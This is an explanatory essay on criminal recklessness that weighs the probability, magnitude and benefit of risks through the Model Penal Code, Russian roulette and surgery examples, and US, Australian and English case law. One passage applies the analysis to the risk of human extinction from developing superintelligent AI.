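# When is a small risk of catastrophe unjustifiable? Probability, magnitude and benefit in judging recklessness

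## What makes taking a risk reckless?

Recklessness is knowingly taking a substantial and unjustifiable risk of harm. Criminal law uses it to distinguish some punishable killings from accidents, while in ordinary speech people use the word more loosely to criticise anyone who gambles with the safety of others. Most of the cases that shaped the idea are small in scale, involving a car, a gun or an operation. Suppose someone knowingly takes a 1% chance of killing everyone alive for a 99% chance of achieving a very large good, such as an end to most disease, with nobody hurt. Is that person reckless?

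People who quickly judge a 1% risk of extinction to be reckless are relying on how bad the outcome would be, while those who quickly judge that it isn't are relying on how unlikely the outcome is and how much good would come in the other 99% of cases. Criminal lawyers have long had to weigh these considerations against each other and have a settled vocabulary for doing so, although nobody developed it with extinction in mind.

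### The legal definition

The most common definition of recklessness in the United States is in section 2.02(2)(c) of the *Model Penal Code*. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, practising lawyers and law professors, adopted the Code in 1962 as a model that state legislatures could enact, change or ignore. In the foreword to the official edition (1985), Herbert Wechsler, who led the drafting, counted thirty-four new state codes between 1962 and 1983 that were influenced by it, though some states borrowed far more than others.

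Under the definition, a person acts recklessly towards some element of an offence, such as another person's death, when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that his conduct will bring it about. Disregarding the risk must also be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same position, given what the person was doing, why, and what he knew at the time. All four parts of the definition (conscious disregard, a substantial risk, an unjustifiable risk and a gross deviation) bear on the 1% case.

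*Conscious disregard* means that the person knows of the risk and acts anyway, even if he hopes to avoid the harm. It is less clear how specific his knowledge must be. In *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?* (2003), a critique of the Code's rules on guilty states of mind, Kenneth Simons describes a driver who runs a red light knowing that this is dangerous but not knowing that a pedestrian is near. If the driver must know about the pedestrian, many people who knowingly take risks will not count as reckless. If a general sense of danger is enough, most carelessness becomes recklessness, since nearly every driver knows that distraction causes crashes. The person in the 1% case meets either standard, because he knows both the harm and the odds.

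*Substantial* refers to the size of the risk. The Code gives no figure for it, and lawyers dispute whether the risk must meet a separate minimum or its size is simply weighed against the reasons for acting.

Whether a risk is *unjustifiable* depends on those reasons, but the person does not have to recognise that they are inadequate. Simons imagines a speeding driver who sees a pedestrian and tells his passenger that he can probably avoid him, "but anyway, it's worth the risk". The driver knows about the danger but wrongly judges the risk worth taking, and on Simons's reading of the Code's official commentary that is enough for recklessness. Joshua Dressler, whom Simons cites, would instead require the prosecution to prove that the defendant was aware of the likelihood that the risk was unjustifiable. On the more usual view, someone who takes a 1% chance of killing everyone for the sake of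 a great good is justified only if the good actually warrants that risk, however sincerely they believe it does.

*Gross deviation* is a matter of degree, and an ordinary lapse of judgement does not make a person a criminal. A court compares the defendant with a law-abiding person in the same situation. According to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains that state's version of the rule, the situation would include blindness or a blow to the head but not the defendant's intelligence or temperament.

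The drafters acknowledged that the four parts are not a formula. In a 1955 comment that the Hawaii commentary reprints, Wechsler conceded that any wording of the final value judgement would "beg the question in the last analysis". Jurors know which factors to consider but not how much weight to give each, so they have to look at the conduct and decide whether it deserves condemnation.

### Between knowledge and negligence

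The Code has four guilty states of mind: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. In *Borden v. United States* (2021), Justice Elena Kagan, writing for four members of the U.S. Supreme Court, ranked them in that order, from most to least blameworthy, and illustrated the first two with drivers. A driver who steers at a neighbour he hates, wanting to hit him, acts with purpose. A getaway driver who sees a pedestrian in the way and keeps going, knowing he will run the man over, acts with knowledge, even though he would prefer a clear road. For a result such as death, knowledge means awareness that the result is "practically certain".

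Recklessness and negligence come lower in the series. A driver who races through a crowded crossing, aware that he may hit someone and hoping that he won't, is reckless. If he is reading a message and never notices the crossing, he is negligent, because he should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk but was not. The Code defines both recklessness and negligence in terms of a "substantial and unjustifiable" risk, so awareness is the main difference between them. Kagan describes what they share as "insufficient concern with a risk of injury".

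Prison sentences reflect the ranking. In the Australian state of Victoria, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *The legal concept of recklessness*, the maximum for causing serious injury is ten years' imprisonment if the offender acted negligently, fifteen if recklessly and twenty if intentionally.

Recklessness can be hard to distinguish from negligence because people can talk themselves out of seeing a risk. In *People v. Strong*, a 1975 New York case that Simons discusses, the defendant claimed he could stop a person's heartbeat and then stab him without harm. He drove three knives and a hatchet into a man's chest, and the man died. New York's highest court held that the jury should have had the option of convicting him of negligent homicide instead of reckless manslaughter, because it might have found that he failed to perceive the danger. By contrast, a Texas court upheld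 a conviction for reckless manslaughter over a "quick-draw" game with a loaded gun, and it seems to have made no difference whether the defendant thought the risk was minimal.

Oddly, studying a risk carefully can make a person more culpable for taking it. Someone who honestly puts the chance of disaster at zero, on poor grounds, may be only negligent. Someone who studies the matter carefully, estimates the chance at 1% and proceeds has the awareness that recklessness requires. But if the disaster happened and people died, that person would not have killed knowingly in the Code's sense, because 1% is nowhere near practical certainty.

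### Russian roulette and the surgeon

Two examples pull apart the size of a risk and the reasons for taking it.

In the first, a man puts one cartridge into a six-chambered revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at another person's head and pulls the trigger. His only reason is the thrill. The Colorado Supreme Court used a nearly identical example in *People v. Hall* (2000), in a passage that Simons quotes. The court called the risk of death substantial even though the chance of death is no more than one in six.

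In *Commonwealth v. Malone* (1946), a case before the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, 17-year-old James Malone had suggested a game of "Russian Poker" to his 13-year-old friend William Long, who told him to go ahead. Malone held the revolver to Long's side and pulled the trigger three times, and the third pull killed him. Malone testified that he had loaded the chamber next to the firing position and had not expected the gun to go off. The judges put the danger at "at least sixty per cent", which is the chance that the gun fires within three pulls, without a fresh spin, if one of five chambers is loaded. They upheld a conviction for second-degree murder, even assuming he never meant to hurt his friend. The homicide provisions of the later Model Penal Code, as reprinted by Open Casebook, also class a reckless killing as murder if the circumstances show "extreme indifference to the value of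 human life".

The second example is Wechsler's, from the 1955 comment. A surgeon performs an operation that she knows is very likely to kill the patient, but she reasonably believes the patient has no safer option. Her patient's risk of death may be nine in ten, compared with one in six for the man facing the revolver, yet she is not reckless. Judging the two acts by probability of death alone would wrongly make hers the more reckless.

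The surgeon's defence depends on the alternatives as much as on her good intentions. If she knew that a drug would have cured the patient at little risk, the same operation at the same odds would be indefensible. It also matters, at least morally, that the patient who bears the risk is the one who stands to gain, whereas the target of the revolver gains nothing from the game even if he survives.

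### Probability, magnitude and expected value

Probability is how likely the harm is, and magnitude is how bad it would be. In *United States of America v. Artemas Boyd* (2007), Judge Richard Posner described dangerousness as a function of both. In his account, a dangerous act is reckless when its potential harm is "wildly disproportionate" to any benefit the act might be expected to bring. Danger alone does not make an act reckless, he wrote, since hunting quail is dangerous even when the hunter takes care.

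The usual way of putting probability and magnitude together is expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose the surgeon's patient will live six months without the operation. With it, there is a 90% chance of dying on the table and a 10% chance of living another twenty years. The expected remaining life with the operation is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 20 = 2 years,

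against half a year without it. By this measure the operation is a good bet even though it will probably kill. If a successful operation bought only three more years, the sum would be 0.3 years and the patient would do better to decline, with the chance of dying on the table exactly as before. The roulette case needs less arithmetic. If the victim would otherwise live forty years, one pull of the trigger costs him 40 ÷ 6, or nearly seven years of expected life, and a thrill for somebody else is all there is to set against it.

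In the opening case, the same calculation gives 80 million expected deaths, which is 1% of the roughly eight billion people alive. A large enough benefit could outweigh that number on paper, so neither "it is only 1%" nor "it is everyone" is a complete answer.

The figure of 80 million deaths is an average over two possible outcomes, one in which everybody dies and one in which nobody does. Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths treats a 1% chance of losing everyone as equal to the certain loss of 80 million people. Whether it is equally bad, or much worse because nobody would be left to recover, is a question about values. The calculation also requires a probability. Surgeons can usually get one from earlier patients, but there is no such record for a danger that has never materialised.

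### A legal finding and a moral criticism

Calling someone reckless can be a legal finding, meaning that a court has established the state of mind required for a particular offence. Recklessness is not a crime by itself. Reckless manslaughter, for example, also requires a death, and under the Code the prosecution must prove every element beyond a reasonable doubt. Some offences consist of creating a risk, even if no harm follows. Artemas Boyd, the defendant in Posner's case, fired six shots into the air in central Indianapolis at three in the morning and hit nobody, but the judges still found that he had committed such an offence under Indiana law.

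People can morally criticize a risk as reckless even if it breaks no law, injures no one and never leads to a trial. They can also do so before any harm occurs, which matters for the largest risks. If someone gambled with everyone's life, no court could prosecute them for causing deaths, because either no one would be left to hold the trial or no one would have died.

The everyday meaning of "reckless" can mislead here. The Victorian Law Reform Commission notes that in ordinary usage a reckless person is "utterly careless" about consequences, but the legal idea also covers people who are not careless at all. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a 2023 threats case, the Supreme Court described recklessness as involving a "deliberate decision to endanger another" (quoted on Ballotpedia's page on the case). Someone who carefully estimates a danger, worries about it and then goes ahead may be diligent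 in the everyday sense. The moral question is still whether their reasons were good enough. The Code's four parts are a reasonable guide to that question, but applying them doesn't imply that the person has broken a law.

Artificial intelligence has made the question urgent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that in September 2026 millions of people learned that leading AI researchers, including some at the companies building the technology, put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more, and that the issue reached the US Senate. The same companies promise larger benefits than any surgeon could offer.

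In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) rejects some critics' comparison of AI development to Russian roulette. He thinks developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is more like bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. Like the operation, it might kill at once, but about 170,000 people already die every day, and everyone now living will die too without a radical advance in medicine. He also states the opposing worry that it would be "wildly irresponsible" to expose the whole species to a one-in-ten chance of annihilation.

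His analogy fits people now alive, whose interests he sets out to weigh in the paper, better than it fits humanity as a whole. The heart patient who refuses surgery dies, but if humanity declined to build superintelligence, it would continue, with individuals dying and others being born as they always have.

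## Are "substantial" and "unjustifiable" two tests or one?

Lawyers read the Model Penal Code's phrase "substantial and unjustifiable risk" in two ways. Some think the prosecution must first show that the risk was substantial, and only then that the reasons for taking it were inadequate. Others think the test is a single comparison of the risk with the reasons for taking it. The choice could decide a case about a 1% chance of killing everyone. Under the two-step reading, if 1% is too small to be "substantial", the court would not consider whether the promised benefits justified the risk.

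### The threshold reading and the balancing reading

In his 2003 critique of the Code, Simons sets out both possibilities. On the threshold reading, "substantial" means a fixed minimum probability, whatever the harm and whatever the reasons for taking the risk. The Code gives no number, so Simons uses 5% as an illustration. A person would commit reckless manslaughter only if he was aware of at least a 5% chance of causing a death, and would recklessly sell alcohol to a minor only if he was aware of at least a 5% chance that the buyer was under age. Simons compares this with the Code's treatment of knowledge, which also requires a fixed level of awareness. Someone who is practically certain that he will kill has knowledge, however good or bad his motives.

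On the balancing reading there is no fixed minimum, and how large a risk must be depends on how poor the reasons for taking it are. Simons imagines a man drag-racing in what he reasonably believes is an abandoned car park, and another who fires a gun into the air to frighten somebody. The chance of killing anyone may be tiny in both cases, but the reasons for either act are so poor that a tiny chance might be enough. The seriousness of the harm could matter too. Simons suggests that a 1% risk of death might count as substantial, while a risk of injury might need to be 10%.

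A little notation makes the difference plain. Let *p* be the chance of harm as the person sees it, *H* how bad the harm would be, and *R* the weight of the reasons for acting. On the threshold reading an act is reckless if

*p* ≥ 5%, and *p* × *H* greatly exceeds *R*.

On the balancing reading it is reckless if

*p* × *H* greatly exceeds *R*.

This is a simplification, because real jurors weigh these things loosely rather than multiplying them, and "greatly" stands in for the Code's "gross deviation". But it shows that the readings give different results only when the chance of harm is below the minimum and the reasons for taking the risk are still plainly inadequate.

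On an intermediate view, the minimum probability for a substantial risk falls as the harm gets worse but doesn't depend on the reasons for taking the risk. "Substantial" and "unjustifiable" would still be two tests, but the first would combine probability with magnitude, as the Colorado Supreme Court did in *People v. Hall* when it called a one-in-six chance of death substantial.

### What the drafters left open

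The wording suggests two tests, and so do some of the usual examples. Drawing on the Code's official commentary, the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Recommendations for Chapter 2 of the Revised Criminal Code* (2016) explains that opening an umbrella in a crowd is not reckless, because the risk is insubstantial, whereas open-heart surgery carries a substantial risk that the circumstances justify. But the umbrella example also fits the balancing reading, since staying dry is a good enough reason to run a minute risk of poking someone.

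A better argument for two tests is that, on Simons's reading of the commentary, the defendant must be aware that the risk is substantial but need not recognise that it is unjustifiable. David Treiman's 1981 article *Recklessness and the Model Penal Code*, on which Simons relies, treats justification as largely an objective matter for the jury, although the jury considers the circumstances as the defendant knew them. Treiman also noted that some states define recklessness more clearly, as the conscious and unjustifiable disregard of a substantial risk, so that "unjustifiable" describes the decision to ignore the risk rather than the risk itself.

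If a defendant must know that a risk is substantial but need not know that it is unjustifiable, the two can hardly be the same test. And if the size that counts as substantial depended on how good his reasons were, he could not know that the risk was substantial without also knowing how poor his reasons were. A supporter of the balancing reading can reply that the defendant needs to know only the rough odds and the relevant facts, and that the jury then decides whether those odds were too high for his purpose.

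The main evidence on the other side is a footnote in which the drafters remarked that "less substantial risks might suffice for liability" where a person has "no pretense of any justification" for running them. If a smaller risk is enough when the reasons are worse, then how large the risk must be depends on the reasons for running it. Simons counts the footnote in favour of the balancing reading but concludes that the drafters' intention is unclear. They wrote only "might", and "less substantial" could mean either smaller than usual or too small to be substantial at all. If it means smaller than usual, there would still be a minimum, but a lower one.

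The ambiguity matters most for people who see a risk and believe it is tiny. Awareness usually separates recklessness from negligence, but Simons points out that on the threshold reading, awareness of *some* risk is not enough. A speeding driver who is supremely confident in his skill may know that a collision is possible but believe the chance is well below any minimum. He would then be negligent at most, even if his confidence was absurd. In *In re William G.* (1997), a youth rode a shopping cart on two wheels through a busy car park, wrongly believing that he was skilful enough to miss the cars. An Arizona appeals court accepted that he was not consciously aware of the risk of damaging them.

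Australian federal law seems to leave less room for this defence. In its *Definitions of recklessness*, the Victorian Law Reform Commission explains that the accused must have been aware of some risk, but that whether the risk was substantial depends on how a reasonable observer would see it. A court can therefore treat someone as aware of a substantial risk even if he thought it was minor.

### A roulette machine with very long odds

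Larry Alexander argued against the fixed minimum in a 2000 article, *Insufficient Concern*. In his example, as Simons reports it, the defendant deliberately uses a Russian roulette machine on an unwilling victim, and the machine has an extremely low probability of killing.

If the machine has a thousand chambers and one cartridge, the chance of death is 0.1%. That is far below 5%, so on the threshold reading the man who pulls the trigger is not reckless. Yet he is doing the same thing as the man with the ordinary revolver, for the same thrill and with no more consent from the victim. The example works against any minimum, because adding chambers could bring the odds below whatever figure a legislature chose without giving the user a better reason to pull the trigger.

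Alexander concluded that recklessness is a sliding scale. Knowingly imposing even a tiny risk can be reckless if nothing justifies it, and knowingly imposing a large one can be acceptable. He and Kimberly Ferzan developed the argument in *The Essence of Culpability* (2009), a chapter of their book *Crime and Culpability*, where they maintain that the substantiality requirement is not independent of the justifiability requirement. The argument is hard to resist as a matter of ethics when the machine is compared with the surgeon whose operation will probably kill. The surgeon is not reckless, so a high probability of death is not enough to make an act reckless, and it does not seem necessary either. Probability then matters only when weighed against the reasons for taking the risk.

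Joshua Dressler replied to Alexander in the same year. In a passage that Simons quotes, Dressler proposes defining recklessness as risk-taking that is "substantially or grossly unjustifiable". This definition requires a substantial gap between the risk and the reasons for taking it, rather than a substantial risk. Dressler and Alexander disagree over whether the defendant must realise that he is probably in the wrong, but they are closer on substantiality, since neither formula contains a minimum probability.

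Dressler's wording would excuse people whose reasons fall only a little short. Its implications for very long odds are less clear, because one can measure the shortfall in proportion to the benefit or in absolute terms. If the victim would otherwise live another forty years, one pull on the thousand-chamber machine shortens his expected life by 0.04 years, or about two weeks. With a billion chambers, the loss is just over a second. In proportion to the benefit, both risks are as unjustifiable as a risk can be, since somebody else's thrill counts for nothing. In absolute terms, the billion-chamber risk is trivial, and many people would hesitate to send anyone to prison for it.

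### The ill-wishing stroller and the careful driver

Simons, in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?* (2010), a review of Alexander and Ferzan's book, tests that hesitation with the case of Franklin, who could stay at home but instead strolls through a crowd. He does so only because he sadistically hopes that somebody will collide with him and be hurt. The danger is minuscule, and presumably no greater than the danger from anyone else walking there. But Franklin has no decent reason for imposing it, so on Alexander and Ferzan's principles his walk is a crime. Simons presents this as an objection an unfriendly critic would make. He calls himself a friendly critic, who finds their positions sometimes extreme but "not (quite) absurd".

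Alexander and Ferzan accept a similar result in an example of their own. Frankie drives carefully to the house of a person she intends to murder. Even careful driving puts other people at some risk, and the trip's only benefit goes to Frankie and has no social value. They conclude that the drive is itself reckless, apart from the planned murder. Simons thinks this seems correct, but adds that even a small favour would probably make the driving justifiable, for example if Frankie drove instead of cycling so that she could drop a friend at a shop on the way.

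Simons also thinks consent can explain why many small risks are innocent. Deborah, another of the book's characters, drives carefully but gets only the slightest enjoyment from it, and Alexander and Ferzan consider it a close case whether she is justified. Simons replies that she does no wrong if other drivers and pedestrians would not object to safe driving for such slight reasons. But he thinks people would readily call Frankie reckless if she walked to her victim's house with a gun strapped to her back and it misfired, even if the gun, as far as she knew, was no more dangerous to passers-by than her car. The public is much less likely to consent to the gun, even hypothetically.

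Consent distinguishes Franklin from the man with the roulette machine better than any minimum probability could. People who walk through crowds accept a small chance that a stranger will bump into them, and that chance is the same whatever the stranger hopes will happen. The victim of the machine has not accepted any risk from it. A fixed minimum would have to treat the two cases alike if their odds were the same.

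Simons partly agrees with Alexander and Ferzan about substantiality. He would reject the Code's substantial-risk threshold, or at least add a rule that someone with an especially unjustifiable reason may not impose even a "less than substantial" risk. In 2003 he had suggested simply deleting "substantial", so that the defendant would need to have consciously disregarded only "a risk", provided it was unjustifiable. He conceded that this might be less precise than a fixed minimum. The added rule would keep a minimum except when the defendant's reason was especially unjustifiable, which is close to what the drafters suggested in their footnote.

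### Three gambles under both readings

The table applies each reading to three risks of death, using Simons's illustrative minimum of 5%. In the roulette cases, the player wants a thrill and the target has not agreed to take part. The operation is the patient's only real hope, and she has consented. As in the earlier example, her life expectancy is half a year without the operation and twenty years if it succeeds, so she can expect 0.25 × 20 = 5 years by having it.

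| Act | Chance of death | Threshold reading | Balancing reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roulette, 1 chamber in 6 | 16.7% | Above 5%, and a thrill is no justification: reckless | Large risk, nothing to outweigh it: reckless |
| Roulette, 1 chamber in 1,000 | 0.1% | Below 5%, so the reasons never come up: not reckless | Small risk, but still nothing to outweigh it: reckless |
| Surgery | 75% | Above 5%, but justified: not reckless | Very large risk, outweighed by the chance of a longer life: not reckless |

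Only the thousand-chamber machine divides the two readings.

### How legislatures and courts have handled the two words

According to the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission, seven American states depart from the Code by leaving "unjustifiable" out of their definitions of recklessness, negligence or both, and five of those seven also leave out the size of the risk. The Commission's own draft requires awareness of a substantial risk and a gross deviation from reasonable care, but omits justifiability because the Commission considers it covered by "gross deviation". Jurors applying that standard would consider how likely and how severe the harm was, what the person was trying to achieve and how likely he was to achieve it. They would therefore weigh the probability of harm twice, first on its own and then as part of the overall judgement.

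Paul Robinson (2003), in *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*, would go further and delete both adjectives from the definitions of recklessness and negligence. He thinks they add nothing there, since a jury will more readily find a gross deviation when the risk is larger or harder to justify. He would use them instead in a separate rule on which risks people may not create. Under that rule, a risk is "substantial and unjustified" if creating it departs from the care a reasonable person would take, given its nature, its degree and the circumstances. The two words together therefore set a single test. Robinson suggests that the rule might allow someone to use dynamite to build a hospital but not to entertain an explosives club.

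Australia's federal Criminal Code seems to take the opposite approach. Section 5.4 separately requires that a person be "aware of a substantial risk that the result will occur" and that taking the risk be unjustifiable in the circumstances known to him. On its face, this is the threshold reading without a figure. *5.4 Recklessness*, part of the Attorney-General's Department guide for practitioners, says the legislature appears to have chosen "substantial risk" for its "irreducible indeterminacy of meaning". The same two words apply to murder and to the most trivial federal offences.

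The guide also reports a view that would largely merge the two tests. Successive editions of *Howard's Criminal Law*, an Australian textbook, maintain that the meaning of "substantial" varies with how far society accepts the conduct. If the conduct has no redeeming social value, anything more than a "bare logical possibility" of harm is substantial. On that view, the man with the thousand-chamber machine would be reckless even if it had a billion chambers. Other textbook writers are more cautious, and the courts have had few chances to settle the point. The Department notes that there are no reported cases in which a plea of justification defeated a charge of recklessness. It suggests that prosecutors do not bring charges where the risk was justified, and that defendants with a good excuse can usually rely on duress or emergency instead.

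In New South Wales, where recklessness is defined by judge-made law, Australia's High Court has come close to adopting Howard's scale for offences other than murder. Under the Court's decision in *Aubrey*, as described in the Victorian Law Reform Commission's report *Recklessness*, foresight of a bare possibility of harm is enough when an act has no social utility. The Court's examples were stabbing a horse with a hay fork and wrenching a gas meter off its supply pipe for the money in it. If the act has even slight social utility, the accused must have foreseen "a real possibility". The Commission called these gradations "rather tortured" and declined to recommend them for Victoria.

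English judges have dropped the word "substantial". In *R v G* (2003), an arson case, the House of Lords held that someone is reckless about a result if he knows it might happen and goes ahead anyway, when the facts he knows make that unreasonable, according to the Law Gazette's summary. Under the guidance English judges use to direct juries, the word "risk" needs no qualification. The Law Commission of England and Wales had already said in 1978 that the law need not specify a degree of risk. A small chance of harm can still be a good defence, but only because it helps to show that the person acted reasonably. This is the balancing reading in practice, although there is some doubt whether it extends to the older offences of wounding and causing serious injury under an 1861 statute.

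England is useful evidence that a legal system can manage without a minimum probability. The Victorian Law Reform Commission criticises the English approach for the extra question that juries have to answer and for the archaic language of the older offences, but it does not complain that prosecutors are pursuing people like Franklin.

### What a minimum achieves and what it costs

One argument for a minimum is that people should be able to find out in advance what the law forbids. Robinson thinks the Code fails most badly here, because other people cannot learn which risks to avoid from a verdict that one defendant was reckless given his own knowledge and situation. A published figure would be firmer guidance than an instruction to weigh one's reasons, but it would help only people who knew the odds. Someone holding a revolver can count the chambers, but a driver about to overtake on a hill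 does not know whether the chance of a fatal crash is 0.1% or 5%.

A minimum level of risk might also restrain juries. Simons objects that Alexander and Ferzan's model jury instruction gives no guidance about which reasons justify a risk, and with no minimum either, jurors could convict someone for very little more than an unpleasant motive. Hindsight makes this worse. Robinson cites research showing that people significantly overestimate a risk once the harm has happened, as it always has in a manslaughter trial. But a minimum would protect defendants only partly, because jurors who overestimate a risk may wrongly place it above the minimum.

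Lawyers in Victoria have argued over a milder version of this issue. There the accused must have foreseen that harm was probable, which the courts take to mean likely rather than more than 50%. In a submission to the Victorian Law Reform Commission, the barristers Dann and Ralph (2023) quote a senior judge's warning that requiring only foresight of a possibility would be a "very substantial reduction" in the culpability needed for a conviction. The Commission also lists the concern that a possibility test might catch risks that society accepts. Both concerns are strongest when nothing else limits liability, and a requirement that the risk be unreasonable, as in England, removes much of the danger.

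The remaining argument for requiring a minimum level of risk is that it protects ordinary activities. Everyone who drives, builds or plays golf puts other people at some risk, and it would be intolerable if all of them were potential criminals. Most of them have adequate reasons, so they are safe on either reading. But with a minimum, people who impose smaller risks don't have to satisfy a court that an outing was worthwhile or that their motives were decent. This protection has some value because police and prosecutors can make mistakes.

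These are reasons to limit the power to punish, so they have much less force when the question is only whether a gamble was morally reckless. A rule for juries also does not settle whether a rational person may ignore very small chances.

One drawback of a fixed minimum probability is that it is arbitrary. If the minimum were 5%, Russian roulette would be reckless with twenty chambers but not with twenty-one. The minimum can also be set too high. Courts in Victoria for a time required that harm be more likely than not. According to the Attorney-General's Department, they abandoned this test when they had to apply it to Russian roulette, where a single pull of the trigger carries a one-in-six risk, too low to meet it.

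The more serious problem is that a fixed minimum ignores magnitude. A 5% minimum would apply both to selling beer to a teenager and to killing everyone alive. Under that test, a person who took a 4% chance of ending humanity to win a bet would not be reckless, although the expected number of deaths would be 320 million. Someone who took a 1% chance of ending humanity to cure most disease would not be reckless either, and nobody would need to consider the value of the cure.

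Supporters of two tests can avoid this result by letting the minimum fall as the harm grows. If a 1% risk to one life may be substantial, as Simons suggests, it is hard to see how a 1% risk to eight billion lives could be insubstantial. The person in the 1% case would then have to justify taking the risk on either reading.

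## How do criminal courts treat a low probability of grave harm?

Criminal courts have decided cases about deaths that were unlikely when the defendant acted. One of the most detailed opinions is the Colorado Supreme Court's *People v. Hall* (2000), which arose from a death on a ski slope.

### The skier at Vail

On 20 April 1997, Nathan Hall finished his shift as a lift operator on Vail mountain and skied down towards the base. He was a former racer whose school coach had taught him to ski under control. A local judge who was also skiing saw Hall pass at about three times the judge's own speed. Hall was heading straight down the slope, leaning back, with his ski tips in the air and his arms out for balance. He flew off a knoll, saw people below him and could not stop because of the bumps. He hit Allen Cobb, who was crossing the slope, and a single blow fractured the thickest part of Cobb's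 skull and killed him.

Prosecutors charged Hall with reckless manslaughter. A county court dismissed the charge at a preliminary hearing, which tests only whether there is enough evidence for a trial. The district court agreed on appeal, holding that a risk of death is substantial only if death is "at least more likely than not", and that nobody would put the chance of killing someone by skiing too fast at 50%. Earlier Colorado opinions had used the words "likelihood" and "probability" loosely, and the district court took them literally.

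The Supreme Court reversed the decision and sent Hall to trial. Justice Bender wrote that a risk can be substantial even when the chance of harm is "well below fifty percent", because a court must consider both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. He gave the one-in-six revolver as an example. Conversely, a fairly high chance of a very minor harm is probably not a substantial risk. Bender named no minimum probability, and he accepted that Hall's chance of killing somebody was "probably slight". A detective had testified that he knew of only two other deaths from collisions between skiers on the mountain in eleven years.

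That record is weaker evidence about Hall than it seems, because most of the skiers it covers were presumably in control. Bender insisted that a court look at what the defendant actually did, not at a general description such as "skiing too fast" or "driving a truck". Anyone can make a risk look small by describing the act broadly enough to include many harmless cases. Installing a heater, for example, is usually safe. But in a Connecticut case, someone had wired a 120-volt heater to a 240-volt circuit and made other mistakes, and the judges found a substantial risk of a deadly fire.

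The decision is good authority on what "substantial" means in Colorado but weaker evidence of how a jury would weigh a slight risk, because at that stage the judges had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution. They said they were not deciding whether Hall was guilty.

### Does magnitude count twice?

A Colorado court first decides whether a risk is substantial, based on the likelihood and magnitude of the harm. It then decides whether the risk was unjustifiable by weighing the purpose of the conduct "relative to how substantial the risk is". The gravity of the harm therefore matters at both stages, and a defendant might object that the same fact is counted against him twice. It presumably matters again when the court asks whether his conduct was a gross deviation from reasonable care.

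As a matter of logic, the complaint fails. In the notation used earlier, *p* is the chance of harm, *H* is how bad it would be and *R* is the weight of the reasons for acting. If *M* is the minimum for a substantial risk, the prosecution must show that

*p* × *H* is at least *M*, and *p* × *H* greatly exceeds *R*.

*H* appears in both conditions, but it is not multiplied by itself. The prosecution must prove both conditions, so adding the first can only make a conviction harder to obtain. Counting magnitude in both therefore makes no one guilty who would otherwise be innocent, although some people who took unjustifiable risks will go free because those risks were too small.

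Jurors may count the gravity of a harm twice. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug with a 2% chance of killing her. She would otherwise live another forty years, and if the drug works she will live three years longer. The risk reduces her expected life by 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 years, while the expected gain is 0.98 × 3 = 2.94 years, so taking the drug is sensible. A juror might call the risk "substantial" because death is so grave, and then ask whether three extra years could justify a *substantial* risk of something as grave as death. He would have counted the gravity of death both in calling the risk substantial and in weighing it against the benefit, and he might condemn a good decision. He could avoid this mistake by weighing the original odds and harm against the benefit and ignoring the label.

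The harm in a manslaughter case is always a death, so unless the number of victims counts, magnitude cannot make one risk of death more substantial than another. It can only lower the probability required in all such cases, and Bender did not say by how much. He wrote that "only a slight risk of death" is needed to meet the requirement that the defendant risked a death and not some lesser injury, but he did not hold that every slight risk of death is substantial.

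### Remarks from Utah and Alaska

To support his point about magnitude, Bender quoted a footnote from the Utah Supreme Court's *State v. Standiford* (1988): "If the potential of a risk is death, that risk is always serious." The Utah judges added that, for most people, just "some likelihood" of death "might" be enough to create a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

This is weaker support than it looks. Fred Standiford had stabbed a woman 107 times, so the court did not have to decide how to treat a low probability of death. The judges wanted to distinguish the "grave risk of death" required for one kind of murder from the "substantial and unjustifiable risk" required for manslaughter. They worried that jurors who had just heard about a killing would see no difference, and they decided that this kind of murder required a "highly likely probability" of death. Earlier in the footnote, in a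 sentence Bender did not quote, they also accepted that people may reasonably consider a risk unimportant because the harm is unlikely to occur.

In *Neitzel v. State* (1982), Judge Singleton of the Court of Appeals of Alaska went further, writing that the odds of a drunk driver killing or seriously injuring someone on the way home from a bar "may be as low as one chance in a thousand" and still support a manslaughter conviction if somebody dies. Those odds are the same as in the thousand-chamber roulette machine and far below the 5% that Simons used to illustrate a fixed minimum. Singleton required a much greater risk for murder, and he thought the one-in-six risk from a single trigger pull in Russian roulette was enough.

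He asked jurors to weigh the social utility of the conduct, the magnitude of the risk, the defendant's knowledge of the risk and any precautions the defendant took. By magnitude he meant both the likelihood of harm and its nature. Drunk driving has a little social utility because it gets the driver home, but not enough to excuse even a "very slight though significant and avoidable risk of death". This is close to the balancing reading, although the word "significant" may allow for a minimum level of risk.

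Singleton gave no source for the one-in-a-thousand figure. He did not need it to decide the case, because Stanley Neitzel had repeatedly fired a rifle at his girlfriend as she sat on the ground, and several bullets landed within an inch of her before one killed her. The figure shows how one experienced judge thought about small risks, but it does not settle the law, even in Alaska.

### "Likely", "probable" and "possible" in Australia

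Australian judges have also rejected the 50% threshold, but they have been more reluctant to convict people for taking remote risks. *Boughey v. The Queen* (1986), a High Court of Australia case, concerned a Tasmanian doctor who killed a woman by pressing on the arteries in her neck, which he said he did to increase her sexual excitement. Under Tasmania's code, the killing could be murder if he knew, or ought to have known, that an unlawful act of his was "likely to cause death". His lawyers argued that "likely" meant a chance of more than 50%.

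Justices Mason, Wilson and Deane disagreed, taking "likely" to mean a substantial chance, one that is "real and not remote", whether above or below 50%. They pointed out that a person who knows his act is dangerous has usually had no reason to work out the odds, so it would be unrealistic to make jurors turn his knowledge into a percentage. Chief Justice Gibbs also rejected percentages, but he wanted juries to hear that "likely" means probable and not merely possible. He would have had trial judges avoid the word "chance", even when qualified by "real" or "substantial", because he feared that jurors might convict people of murder who had foreseen death only as a possibility, a result he called "draconian".

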